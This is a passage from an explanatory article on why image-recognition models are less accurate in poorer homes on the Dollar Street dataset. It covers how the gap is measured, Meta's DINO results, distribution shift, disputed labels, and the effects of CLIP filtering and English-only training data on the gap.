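SV is the average squared difference between a model's outputs for two images of the same class, and AV is the same average for two images of different classes. The score approaches 1 when a model gives nearly the same output for any two chairs and very different outputs for a chair and a dog. Computing it requires only ImageNet images, but it predicted the models' ranking on Dollar Street with a correlation of 0.94.

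Models with higher scores tended to have larger absolute income gaps (a correlation of 0.75), so they gained more points on the richer homes. The correlation with the relative gap was −0.378, which the paper treats as no change. However, with 27 models the usual threshold for statistical significance is about ±0.38, so this correlation only just missed it. It is weak evidence that the relative gap was shrinking while the absolute gap grew. The test left out the poorest homes, so the results don't cover severe poverty.

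### When the gap shrinks and the ratio grows

The absolute and relative gaps can easily move in opposite directions when accuracy is low. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 20% to 40% in poorer homes and from 30% to 55% in richer ones. The absolute gap widens from 10 to 15 points, while the relative gap narrows from 33% to 27%.

At higher accuracies, the disagreement is usually between the gap and the ratio of errors. Consider a model that improves from 60% to 75% in poorer homes and from 80% to 92% in richer ones:

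| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 75% | Better |
| Absolute gap | 20 points | 17 points | Better |
| Relative gap | 25% | 18.5% | Better |
| Ratio of error rates | 40 / 20 = 2.0 | 25 / 8 = 3.1 | Worse |

The new model makes 15 fewer mistakes per hundred photographs in poorer homes and 12 fewer in richer ones, so the absolute gap shrinks by 3 points. But it eliminates only 38% of the errors in poorer homes, compared with 60% in richer ones. The developer could therefore truthfully say that the gap had narrowed, even though poorer homes now have three times as many errors as richer ones, up from twice as many.

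The absolute gap is the more natural measure of the burden on an individual user. Someone in a poorer home now gets 17 more wrong labels per hundred photographs than someone in a richer home, down from 20. The ratio better shows how a product's reliability depends on who uses it. For example, a company might remove a warning to double-check the labels once errors among its mostly rich customers fall to 8%, although a quarter of the labels in poorer homes are still wrong.

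Both measures become harder to interpret as accuracy approaches 100%. The absolute gap must shrink because neither group has many errors left, while the ratio can become very large because of a few photographs. With accuracies of 99.9% and 99.5%, the gap is only 0.4 points but the ratio is 5, and in a group of 2,000 photographs the lower error rate would be just two mistakes. The simplest remedy is to publish every group's accuracy so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

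### Three models from Meta

Meta has measured this gap for three of its models, SEERv2 (2022), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), using the same income groups and household averages as Goyal and colleagues. All three models learned mainly from images without human labels. Such models produce features rather than the names of objects, so testing them requires training a classifier on top of those features. SEERv2 learned from about a billion Instagram images, chosen without regard to their content, and DINOv2 from 142 million curated images.

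| Accuracy on Dollar Street (%) | SEERv2 | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income (up to about $90) | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Middle income | 78.5 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| High income (above about $1,700) | 86.6 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Africa | 65.9 | 74.0 | 76.7 |
| Asia | 76.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| The Americas | 81.1 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Europe | 85.6 | 89.7 | 90.7 |

The absolute accuracy gap between low- and high-income homes fell from 26.9 points with SEERv2 to 23.1 with DINOv2 and 21.3 with DINOv3. The ratio of error rates rose from 3.0 to 3.4 and then fell to 3.3. Between SEERv2 and DINOv2, the gap shrank while the ratio grew, as in the invented example. DINOv3 improved slightly on DINOv2 by both measures because accuracy rose by 2.2 points in low-income homes and by only 0.4 in high-income ones.

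These results conflict with the finding that better models have wider gaps. This may be partly because accuracy in the richest homes had already reached 90%, which left more room for improvement elsewhere, and partly because the models were trained differently from most of those that Richards and colleagues tested. The improvement since DINOv2 is modest, and the low-income group has only 62 homes. Both models were tested on the same photographs, so the comparison is fairly precise for those homes, but the change might be slightly different in another set of poor homes.

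Meta reports that DINOv3's accuracy is 23% lower for low incomes than for high ones. This is the relative gap, or the 21.3-point difference divided by the 90.9% accuracy for high incomes. Meta also reports a relative difference of over 14% between Europe and Africa. The figures in the table give an absolute gap of 14.0 points and a relative gap of 15.4%.

In 2023, Meta reported that DINOv2's accuracy was 25.7% lower for Africa than for Europe. In 2025, it put the drop for the same model at more than 17%. Both reports give the same accuracies, 89.7% for Europe and 74.0% for Africa, so the difference can't come from a new test. The absolute gap is 15.7 points, and the relative gap is 17.5%, or 21.2% if divided by the lower accuracy. The 2023 figure is exactly 10 more than the absolute gap, which suggests a subtraction error, but Meta's 2023 figure for income is also wrong. Meta gave 31.7%,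 whereas the relative gap calculated from the accuracies is 25.5%. The later Europe-to-Africa figure of about 17% is the one to use, and the origin of the earlier one remains unclear.

The regional gap also partly reflects income. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) lists 2,141 low-income photographs from Africa and none from Europe. By a rough calculation, if DINOv3's accuracy depended only on a home's income group, it would be 76.5% for Africa and 88.3% for Europe, given the mix of homes in each region. The gap would then be 11.8 points, compared with the 14.0 that Meta measured. The calculation can't show that income is the cause, because more than half of the low-income homes are African, and any difficulty peculiar to African homes would also lower the low-income average.

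None of these audits tested a general chat model, although many people now send their photographs to one. In the *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o on Dollar Street, but only to briefly describe each object's function from its label, so the results do not show whether it could recognise the object in a photograph. DINOv3's gap is a poor guide to how a chat model would perform, because a chat model can draw on the rest of the scene, hedge its answer or ask a question. Testing one would require people to grade free text, as the annotators did in 2019, and to decide whether "something for washing" is an acceptable answer for soap.

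### Why the usual definitions of fairness fit poorly

Researchers have developed several formal definitions of fairness, mostly for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. In this setting, the model's prediction Ŷ and the correct answer Y are each either positive (1) or negative (0), and each person belongs to a group G. DeVries and colleagues considered the main definitions and found that many of them do not fit object recognition well.

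Statistical parity requires every group to receive positive predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

A looser version, known as the 80% rule, allows the rates to differ as long as the lower one is at least 80% of the higher. Either rule makes some sense for loans, because approval is a benefit and people may suspect that past differences in approval were unjust. Either makes little sense for dishwashers, because far more rich homes than poor ones contain one. A model that applied the label equally often to both would have to report nonexistent dishwashers in poor homes or miss real ones in rich homes. Users also want the label to be correct rather than applied at equal rates, since the label itself isn't a benefit.

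Equalized odds takes the correct answer into account. It requires the groups to have the same rate of positive predictions among the true positives, and also among the true negatives:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, G=b), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

An auditor could approximate the recognition gap by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. For soap, the audit would compare how often the model correctly detects it in photographs from poor and rich homes, and how often it reports soap where there is none. The 117 classes used by DeVries and colleagues would require 234 comparisons for every pair of income groups. Each income bin has an average of only about 20 photographs per class, which is too few for most of these comparisons. Overall accuracy avoids this problem by pooling the classes, but it hides which objects the model misses.

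Another definition, individual fairness, holds that similar individuals should receive similar predictions, so someone must decide what makes two cases similar. A pump bottle of soap and a bare block of soap have the same use but look very different. If the auditor judges similarity by appearance, a model can satisfy the definition while labeling every bare block of soap as cheese. Judging similarity by use requires the auditor to know what each object is for, which is roughly the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

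Dollar Street groups photographs by the income of the home pictured, but the person taking a photograph may belong to a different income group. A rich tourist can photograph a poor family's kitchen, for example. An accuracy gap between Dollar Street's income groups therefore does not directly measure how often poor users receive wrong answers. A photograph also usually carries no information about who took it, so a recognition service can't easily apply a correction for the user's group, as some fairness methods require.

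Even for yes-or-no decisions, the definitions can conflict. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. DeVries and colleagues cite a proof that a calibrated classifier can't achieve equalized odds without withholding some of its predictions at random. In object recognition, that could mean refusing to label some photographs from rich homes so that the model serves those households as poorly as it serves others.

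A target of equal accuracy has the same weakness. A developer could close the absolute gap in the earlier example by making the model less accurate in richer homes until both groups were at 75%. This would not raise worst-group accuracy, which rises only when the model improves for the group it serves worst. Goyal and colleagues warn against turning any such measure into a definition of fairness. They call their own measures indicators, partly because a set of 289 homes would soon become unreliable if developers optimised their models for it.

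## Finding out why recognition fails: place, income, appearance and labels

A recognition gap can have several causes that call for different remedies. The training data may include few pictures of soap without a bottle, or the model may have learned to associate every kitchen with a dishwasher. The test may also be at fault, for example if "clay pot" is marked wrong because the photograph is labeled "refrigerator". Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing homes within one country, marking what is unusual about each photograph, and checking whether the labels describe the objects.

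### Three kinds of shift in household photographs

In covariate shift, the distribution of photographs x, written P(x), changes, but the right label y for any given photograph, P(y | x), stays the same. Bare soap, the standard household example, looks nothing like a pump bottle, but people in London and Kathmandu would both call it soap. The setting can change too. DeVries and colleagues mention toothbrushes in homes that have no bathroom.

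Kalluri and colleagues separate these two cases with a formula. They divide a photograph into the object in the foreground, f, and the background, b, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known:

$$P(x, y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(f \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A change in P(f | y) is a design shift, and a change in P(b | y) is a context shift. Kalluri and colleagues give an example of each from a classifier trained only on American photographs. It classified an Asian photograph of an oil lamp as "bouquet", even though a heat map showed that it had relied on the correct part of the picture. For a photograph of an Asian kitchen, it relied on the background and predicted "art studio". These examples are hand-picked, but the average results are consistent with them. Accuracy fell least for food such as bottled water and ice cream, which look much the same in both places, and fell noticeably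 for equipment such as brooms and sewing machines.

The drop was also about equal in both directions. The classifier trained on American objects was 19.4 percentage points less accurate on Asian ones, and a classifier trained on Asian objects was 19.9 points less accurate on American ones. So the Asian photographs don't seem to be inherently harder to classify.

In label shift, each object looks the same everywhere but some objects are more common in some places. Dishwashers are an obvious case. Suppose a model detects 80% of dishwashers and wrongly reports one in 2% of the photographs that have none. If 10% of kitchen photographs from rich homes contain a dishwasher, the model is right in 82% of the cases where it reports one. If only 1% of those from poor homes do, the same model is right in 29%. The general formula for this share, called precision, is

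$$\text{precision} = \frac{\alpha\,\text{TPR}}{\alpha\,\text{TPR} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where α is the share of photographs that contain the object, TPR is the detection rate (80% here) and FPR is the false alarm rate (2%). Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, warn that an audit based on precision can therefore report a gap between groups even when the model's error rates are identical. They tested two classifiers on Dollar Street with four photographs lacking the object for every one that showed it, on every continent. The differences between continents shrank for many objects.

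GeoNet shows how hard it is to isolate label shift. Evening out the mix of categories reduced the accuracy gap for objects from 19.4 to 15.4 points, mostly because accuracy on the American photographs fell from 56.4% to 52.7%. Accuracy on the Asian photographs hardly moved, from 37.0% to 37.3%. For scenes, most of the change came from the Asian photographs, where accuracy rose from 36.3% to 42.6%. The balanced version also dropped about a quarter of the categories, so neither comparison isolates label shift completely.

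In concept shift, the same word covers different things. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes this as a change in the boundaries of the classes. According to Hall and colleagues, about 30% of the "shower" photographs from Asia in Dollar Street show a bucket or basin, compared with under 5% of those from Europe. A model that has learned to recognise showers by their shower heads will fail on the buckets, however many shower heads it sees. Fixing this requires either training the model on pictures of buckets labelled "shower" or changing the label in the test.

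### Where the three kinds are hard to tell apart

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a tidy equation for the total:

$$I(xy;t) = I(x;t) + I(y;t \mid x)$$

Here t indicates whether an example comes from training or from use, and I is the information, in bits, that t provides about the other variables. The first term on the right is covariate shift and the second is concept shift.

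We can tell whether two groups label a picture differently only if both groups contain pictures like it. If no rich home in the data cools its food in a clay pot, we cannot know what a rich family would have called one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the two sets of inputs do not overlap.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids the problem by comparing the groups only where they do overlap. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's expected error on input x when the labels follow the training data P, and $R_Q(x)$ the same when they follow the new data Q. Let S be a set of inputs that could have come from either. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

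$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

Photographs of pens and phones would probably fall in S, since these look similar in rich and poor homes. Clay pots used as refrigerators would fall outside S, so the method would attribute errors on them to a change in inputs, even though many people would blame the label. For the objects that differ most between homes, someone has to look at the pictures to decide whether the inputs or the labels caused the errors.

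### Separating income from place

The African homes in Dollar Street are mostly poor and the European homes are not, so a gap in accuracy between the continents could be due to income. DeVries and colleagues therefore also looked at India alone. They sorted 2,221 Indian photographs by income into bins of about 200 photographs each, and accuracy still rose with income.

The bins are small. The average home in the collection supplied about 77 photographs, so each Indian bin probably represents only two or three families, and one unusual kitchen could change a bin's result by several points. The trend across roughly eleven bins is harder to explain by chance.

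DeVries and colleagues conclude that both income and location partly drive their results. The Indian data support only the claim about income. Accuracy varies with income within India, although richer and poorer Indian homes may also differ in region or in how urban they are. Showing that location matters too requires comparing homes with similar incomes in different countries.

A worked example shows how to do this. Suppose 80% of the photographs from region A come from high-income homes, but only 20% of those from region B do:

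| | High-income share | Accuracy, high income | Accuracy, low income | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 76.0% |
| Region B | 20% | 78% | 56% | 60.4% |
| Region B with A's income mix | 80% | 78% | 56% | 73.6% |

The regional gap is 15.6 points. If region B had A's income mix, the gap would be 2.4 points, so 13.2 points vanish. In symbols, with $w$ for the share of photographs in income group g and $a$ for the accuracy there,

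$$A - B = \sum_g (w_g^A - w_g^B)\,a_g^B + \sum_g w_g^A\,(a_g^A - a_g^B)$$

where the first sum is 13.2 and the second is 2.4. An audit that only reported results by region would suggest a large geographic problem, when the model in fact does almost equally well in both regions at a given income. A developer who responded by collecting photographs from rich homes in region B would gain very little.

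The split depends somewhat on which region's mix the calculation uses. If region A had B's mix instead, its accuracy would be 64.0% and the gap would be 3.6 points, a reduction of 12.0 points rather than 13.2. An auditor should state which mix they used or report both results.

The calculation also does not show that low income causes the errors, since anything that varies with income in both regions, such as indoor lighting, changes along with the income mix. The result also depends on how finely one divides incomes. Goyal and colleagues used a very wide middle group. If its African homes are mostly near the bottom and its European ones near the top, then some of the apparent effect of place is still an effect of income.

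The real data include too few homes to do this calculation reliably. Half of the European homes in Goyal and colleagues' version are high-income, so giving Africa the same income mix would base half of its score on three homes. Europe can't be reweighted to match Africa's mix, because the data include no poor European homes. The previous section's rough estimate of how much of DINOv3's regional gap comes from income has the same weakness.

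Audits of language models use this method too. *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a set of geography questions, gives every income tier the same mix of question types before comparing accuracy across tiers. All the models tested were still more accurate on questions about high-income regions. The gap was 1.0 to 5.8 points when they answered from memory alone.

### Marking what is unusual about each photograph

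A classifier receives only pixels, so income can affect its accuracy only through visible differences between homes. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues tried to identify these differences. They took about 14,000 Dollar Street photographs whose labels matched ImageNet categories and hired ten annotators in Southeast Asia. For each category, the annotators saw three typical photographs and then marked how every other photograph differed from them. They chose an average of 3.2 factors per photograph from a list of 16, which included pose, background, colour, texture, darker lighting and occlusion (something blocking part of the object).

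Annotators marked pose, background and pattern most often, at similar rates for rich and poor homes. The largest difference was in texture, which they marked on 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. Roofs, ceilings and floors varied a great deal with income, while pens and phones hardly varied. Accuracy dropped about three times as much in the categories that varied most between income groups as in those that varied least.

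The researchers then compared the marks with the errors of CLIP, using an error ratio:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among the errors as it is overall, and a ratio of 1 means it is twice as common among the errors.

| Group | Factors most associated with CLIP's errors |
|---|---|
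| All photographs | texture (0.88), occlusion (0.76), smaller object (0.73) |
| Low-income homes | texture (1.7), occlusion (1.2), darker lighting (0.9) |
| High-income homes | smaller object (2.8) |
| Africa | texture (1.6), occlusion (0.9), darker lighting (0.8) |
| Europe | smaller object (2.8), multiple objects (0.7) |

Texture, occlusion and shape were consistently among the main factors for the other models too, whatever their architecture or training method. Some links were much stronger within a single category, such as African sofas, where the ratio for texture was 7.2.

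Texture probably matters less to CLIP's errors in poor homes than its figure of 1.7 suggests. The figure means that texture is 2.7 times as common among those errors as in the comparison photographs. If the comparison is with the other photographs from poor homes, about 28% of the errors there involve texture. If it is with photographs from all homes, about 5% of which are marked for texture, only about 13% of the errors do, which is not much above the 10.2% for photographs from poor homes in general. The second reading fits the other published figures better, because under the first, poor homes would supply a smaller share of CLIP's errors than of the photographs. If the second reading is right, texture is a better sign that a photograph comes from a poor home than that CLIP will get it wrong.

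The choice of typical photographs is another problem, because most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. A mark therefore records how a photograph differs from pictures that models classify easily, so this choice produces some of the association between marks and errors.

Gustafson and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. Accuracy had almost no correlation with the resolution recorded in the image file (below 0.05 in absolute value) and only a weak one with the number of training images in the category (0.10 to 0.22). Neither result rules out much, because the recorded resolution, in dots per inch, is mainly a printing instruction and has little to do with blur, and a category could have thousands of training images but none from a poor home.

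If texture causes errors, a model that relies on it less should do better. The researchers compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to depend less on texture, though they did not train a model on their marks. With the second model, accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income photographs marked for texture, from 18.6% to 21.6% on marked photographs from Africa, and from 32.2% to 33.0% across all photographs.

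The 4.1-point gain applies to about a tenth of the low-income photographs, so it would raise accuracy in poor homes by only about 0.4 points. The gain is also uncertain, because that tenth probably contains no more than about 250 photographs, and 4.1 points amounts to ten of them or fewer. The experiment gives some evidence that texture is a cause, but correcting for it would leave nearly all of the income gap.

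### When the label does not describe the object

The annotators also rejected the labels of 2,476 photographs, or 18.1%. This could have been a cultural misunderstanding, so Gustafson and colleagues showed the disputed photographs to people in several countries. People from the same region as the photograph rejected the label 49.1% of the time, and people from elsewhere rejected it 46.8% of the time.

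The word "refrigerator" does not seem to mean something different in the regions where clay pots serve as refrigerators, since people there are just as likely as people elsewhere to say that the label is wrong. The mismatch more likely comes from the photographers' list. When a home had no refrigerator, they photographed whatever the family used to keep food cool, so the label records what they were asked to photograph rather than what the photo shows. If that is right, the concept shift is between Dollar Street and the training data, which labels things by what they are, and has little to do with differences between cultures.

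Among the disputed photographs, people rejected the label most often for toilet paper (88.4%), refrigerators (83.5%) and toothbrushes (79.3%), and least often for medication (10.0%). Hall and colleagues found that Asian photographs of "toilet paper" often show a source of water and no paper. CLIP's recall for toilet paper in the poorest homes is therefore very low partly because it reasonably left out pictures of water.

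In the *Culture Affordance Atlas*, published in December 2025, Nwatu and colleagues relabelled all of Dollar Street to deal with this. GPT-4o wrote a short description of the affordance, or what the object allows a person to do, for each of 270 topics, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for a bed. A second model captioned each photograph, and GPT-4 picked out the object in the caption that served the function. The researchers corrected 1,458 of these names by hand. The atlas has 367 pairs of objects and functions, each with at least one published source, nearly all of them ethnographic. In one entry, a home in Malawi with an income of $84 a month uses charcoal as toothpaste. Clay pots and cooler boxes both appear under "refrigerator".

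The average mismatch of 38.25% per topic is far higher than the rate in Gustafson and colleagues' study, where people rejected the labels for about 9% of all photographs (about half of the 18.1% in dispute). The Atlas covers more topics and averages over topics instead of photographs, which may explain some of the difference. But it also used GPT-4o to decide what counted as a mismatch, from names that other models had extracted. Twenty-one people in seven countries checked whether the descriptions of functions fitted the photographs, and agreed in 90% of cases, but this does not test the mismatch figure.

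Many of the mismatches behind the 38% figure are probably mild enough for a model to get credit. If they all made the label impossible to match, no sensible model could score above about 62%, yet DINOv3 reached 69.6% even in the poorest homes, although that test used fewer categories.

### What happens when the labels describe functions

Nwatu and colleagues then searched the photographs with CLIP, using the functions in place of the topics. The gap in recall between the richer and poorer halves of the photographs shrank by a median of 6 percentage points across topics. With SigLIP 2, a newer Google model of the same type, it shrank by 11 points. Only the labels changed in each comparison, so their wording must account for part of the original gap.

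But overall recall fell, partly because CLIP again responded to single words. A search for an object that "cleans dishes and utensils" returned pictures of cutlery, and a search describing the use of toilet paper returned cleaning equipment. Searches by function did find some stoves and sofas from poor homes that searches by topic had missed. But when overall recall falls, the gap may also narrow because recall in richer homes starts higher and can fall further, so the 6 points are an uncertain guide to how much of the gap comes from labels. Combining topic and function in one sentence avoided much of this loss, improving recall in poorer homes and lowering it slightly in richer ones.

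### Model error or a label that fits rich homes

Some of the gap is certainly model error. All six systems called the Nepali soap "food", although its correct label is not in dispute. GeoDE's labels should fit well because contributors photographed the objects they were asked for, yet models still did worse on its photographs from Africa than on those from Europe.

But labels matter most where the gaps are largest. Gustafson and colleagues list showers, toilet paper and kitchen sinks among the categories with the biggest differences in accuracy, some above 50 points. All three are also among the ten categories with the most disputed labels. When Hall and colleagues matched Dollar Street's labels to a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories instead of 1,000, one classifier's shortfall in Africa shrank, although the model and the photographs were unchanged.

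Wrong labels plausibly explain a substantial part of the income gap on Dollar Street, but are unlikely to explain all of it. A rough calculation can start from the estimate that about 9% of the labels are wrong and assume that a model is never marked correct on those photographs. If wrong labels were equally common everywhere, they would explain none of the gap. If they were three times as common in the poorest homes as elsewhere, about 19% of labels would be wrong in the poorest homes and 6% elsewhere. DINOv3's accuracy on the correctly labelled photographs would then be about 86% in the poorest homes and 97% in the richest, a gap of 11 points instead of the 21 that Meta measured. The factor of three is only a guess, and models are sometimes marked correct on a mislabelled photograph, so the true effect could well be smaller.

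The part of the gap that comes from labels still matters, because products use labels too. Suppose a family searches its photo album for "refrigerator" and the software leaves out the clay pot that keeps the family's food cool. The software has not misidentified anything, but a search that would have worked for a richer family has failed for this one, regardless of whether an auditor would blame the model or the vocabulary.

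Some objects have no suitable label. Of the 100 rarest objects in the Atlas, 34 are missing from the class lists of all seven well-known datasets checked. These include the charpai (a woven bed common in South Asia), the clay stove and the jerrycan. The count relies on matching names, so it also includes some objects, such as "fragrance", that the datasets probably cover under another word. But a classifier restricted to one of these lists can't give the right answer for a charpai, however good its features are. An app that describes pictures in free text could call it a woven bed, which would serve a blind user well even if that answer would be marked wrong on a test that expected "bed frame".

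## Tracing the gap to training data: origin, language, filtering and scale

Labels explain some of the errors on clay pots and charpais, but all six systems also failed on the Nepali soap, which was labeled correctly, probably because they had learned from few pictures of similar soap. To test that explanation, researchers need to estimate where the training images came from, since large datasets seldom record this. They also need experiments that change only the training data.

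### Estimating where the images came from

Some photographs have a geotag, which records the latitude and longitude where they were taken. DeVries and colleagues obtained geotags from Flickr for images in ImageNet, Open Images and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes with captions) and plotted them beside a map of world population. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia had far too few images for the size of their populations. The method only works for images from Flickr, so the maps show the direction of the skew better than its size.

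Counting only geotagged images can also exaggerate the skew. In *Flickr Africa*, Naggita, LaChance and Xiang (2023) searched Flickr for the names of 54 African countries and four European ones. Switzerland and Sierra Leone have similar populations, but the search found 129,518 geotagged images for Switzerland, about 18 times the 7,303 for Sierra Leone. However, 24% of the Swiss results had geotags, compared with 14% of those for Sierra Leone, so Switzerland had only about 10 times as many results overall.

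The larger counts are less reliable, because a search by country name also returns pictures from elsewhere. Only 5% of the geotagged results for "Chad" were from Chad. More than half were from the United States, presumably because Chad is also a man's name. For "Guinea", the largest share (30%) came from Papua New Guinea.

Nearly every image in a web-scale dataset has a web address, so an auditor can also use the address's country ending and the server's location as clues to the image's origin. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, used both to study DataComp's pool of web images. They could assign a country to the servers of 95.7% of the websites they looked up. But a server's location can be misleading, since a Kenyan newspaper may keep its pictures on an American server, and some companies serve the same site from whichever server is closest to the visitor. Country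 endings avoid this problem, but ".com" doesn't indicate a country.

Basu and colleagues used captions to estimate that Africa supplies 3.8% of the images. Place names can be ambiguous, since Cambridge could be in England or Massachusetts and "buffalo" could mean the city or the animal. The researchers therefore had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pick out the place names in a caption, looked them up in a geographical database, and had Gemini choose among the matches. On 5,000 captions they labelled by hand, 91% of the countries the method assigned were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found. They also trained a classifier to discard images that did not show the object named in the caption, because a caption with the word "house" may belong to a picture of the people inside.

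This method misses every image whose caption names no place. People probably name a place more often when it is unfamiliar to them or their readers. A family in Ohio would caption a picture "our new kitchen", while a traveller would write "kitchen in rural Nepal". If so, the published figures understate both the American share and the overall skew.

Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between a country's total GDP and its number of images. Total GDP depends on both population and income per person, so the correlation does not show how much each contributes. Language also matters. South America accounts for 1.8% of the located images with English captions but 26.4% of those with Spanish captions. A dataset restricted to English captions therefore leaves out many pictures of South American homes that are already on the web.

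### What an English search brings back

The makers of the older datasets found images by typing lists of English words into search engines. DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for several nouns in English and then in Hindi, and the two sets of pictures looked clearly different. The researchers published a few representative results but did not measure the difference. They explain that a word and its translation may refer to things that look different, such as an American wedding and an Indian one. Some household objects also have no English name, so nobody would search for them in English.

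Even when a search returns photos from the right country, they may show it as visitors see it. Naggita and colleagues compared photos' geotags with the home locations on photographers' profiles. Foreigners took 4.3 times as many pictures of Sierra Leone as locals did, but only 1.4 times as many of Switzerland. This method counts an emigrant visiting family as a foreigner, so the figures probably overstate the share of tourists.

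The geotagged Flickr pictures seldom show the inside of a home. Annotators judged that about 90% of a sample showed public places, and the share was almost the same for the African and European countries. If a tenth of each country's geotagged pictures show private settings, Sierra Leone has about 730 such pictures and Switzerland has about 13,000. In most of the African countries, the fewest pictures came from the poorest areas. About 80% of the images were under Flickr's default licence, "All Rights Reserved", so a developer who respects licences could use far fewer of them.

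### How a CLIP filter chooses

Newer datasets start from a crawl of the whole web, which avoids the search terms but brings in much useless text. For each image, the crawler saves the alt text, a description that website owners are supposed to write for people who cannot see the picture, but many write "image1" or a string of advertising terms instead. DataComp's developers removed exact duplicates, sexual content and images that overlapped with their tests, leaving 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

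Developers then compute each pair's CLIP score and discard pairs below a threshold, which varies between projects. The threshold was 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, an English dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. DataComp used a larger version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.243, which keeps the top 30% of pairs. They chose these values because the resulting models did well on tests such as ImageNet.

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to a sample of 12.8 million pairs. English captions made up 35.5% of the texts and passed 48% of the time. Since 30% of all pairs passed, the rate for other languages must have been about 20%. The English share after filtering follows from the same figures:

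$$\frac{0.355 \times 0.48}{0.30} \approx 57\%$$

The filter raised the English share of the pool from about one-third to more than half. Most of the country-code domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English text, the differences between Western and non-Western countries shrank and sometimes disappeared, so much of the geographical effect seems to come from language.

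Hong and colleagues had no data on income, but there are several reasons to expect a filter to drop more pictures from poorer homes. Their captions may be in languages that CLIP handles poorly. The websites they come from may have worse alt text, in which case any good filter would remove more of their images. CLIP also tends to score photographs from poorer homes slightly lower, and near a threshold a small difference in scores can greatly change how many photographs are kept. If scores in the poorest and richest quarters of Dollar Street had a standard deviation of 0.03 around their averages of 0.233 and 0.256, a threshold of 0.25 would keep about 29% of the poorest group's photographs and 58% of the richest group's. The standard deviation and threshold here are invented, and real alt text is noisier than Dollar Street's labels.

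Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next. Their captions are accurate because accurate captions help sell the pictures. A model trained on the filtered data would, for example, learn what kitchens look like from many carefully staged photos.

### Whether the filter widens the income gap

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested how filtering the training data affects the finished model. They trained SigLIP, Google's equivalent of CLIP, separately on three sets of 5 billion image-text pairs: a random sample of English pairs, English pairs selected by CLIP, and pairs selected by another classifier they had trained on unfiltered multilingual web data.

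| Error rate (%) | Random sample | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| Dollar Street objects, all homes | 49.4 | 51.4 | 47.1 |
| Poorest homes (up to $200 a month) | 67.0 | 67.9 | 66.7 |
| Richest homes (above $1,998) | 34.3 | 37.8 | 32.7 |
| Guessing the country of a Dollar Street photograph | 72.5 | 82.8 | 87.8 |

CLIP's selection slightly improved results on ImageNet but worsened them on household objects. The error rate rose most for the richest homes, by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the poorest. The income gap was therefore smaller with the CLIP filter (30.1 points) than with the random sample (32.7). It was also smaller at each of the four earlier points in training that Wang and colleagues report.

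This weakens the argument that CLIP filters harm poor homes in particular, but does not refute it. The random sample and CLIP's selection were both in English, so comparing them cannot show any harm from discarding captions in languages such as Hindi or Swahili. Within English captions, there is little sign that the CLIP filter made recognition in the poorest homes much worse. The other filter improved it slightly, but its selection may have included other languages.

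### The effect of English-only data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of restricting training data to English captions. They trained small SigLIP models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images and captions. The first contained only pairs with English captions, the second included captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second but with every foreign caption machine-translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion pairs during training, and the researchers trained three models on each version to measure chance variation in the results.

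| Accuracy (%) | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding an image's caption) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

Recognition of landmarks improved most. For example, the English-only model mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for Toronto's CN Tower, while the model trained on all languages identified it correctly. Recognition of household objects improved much less, and without translation the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Translation probably helps because the tests use English labels, and a model trained on pictures of soap with Nepali captions may not connect them with the English word.

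The Dollar Street average does not show a larger change in the gap between rich and poor homes. With English-only data, accuracy was 29.9% in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points, and Pouget and colleagues report that the poorer homes gained more. This is better evidence than the 2017 correlations because the researchers changed the training data while keeping the model and the amount of compute the same.

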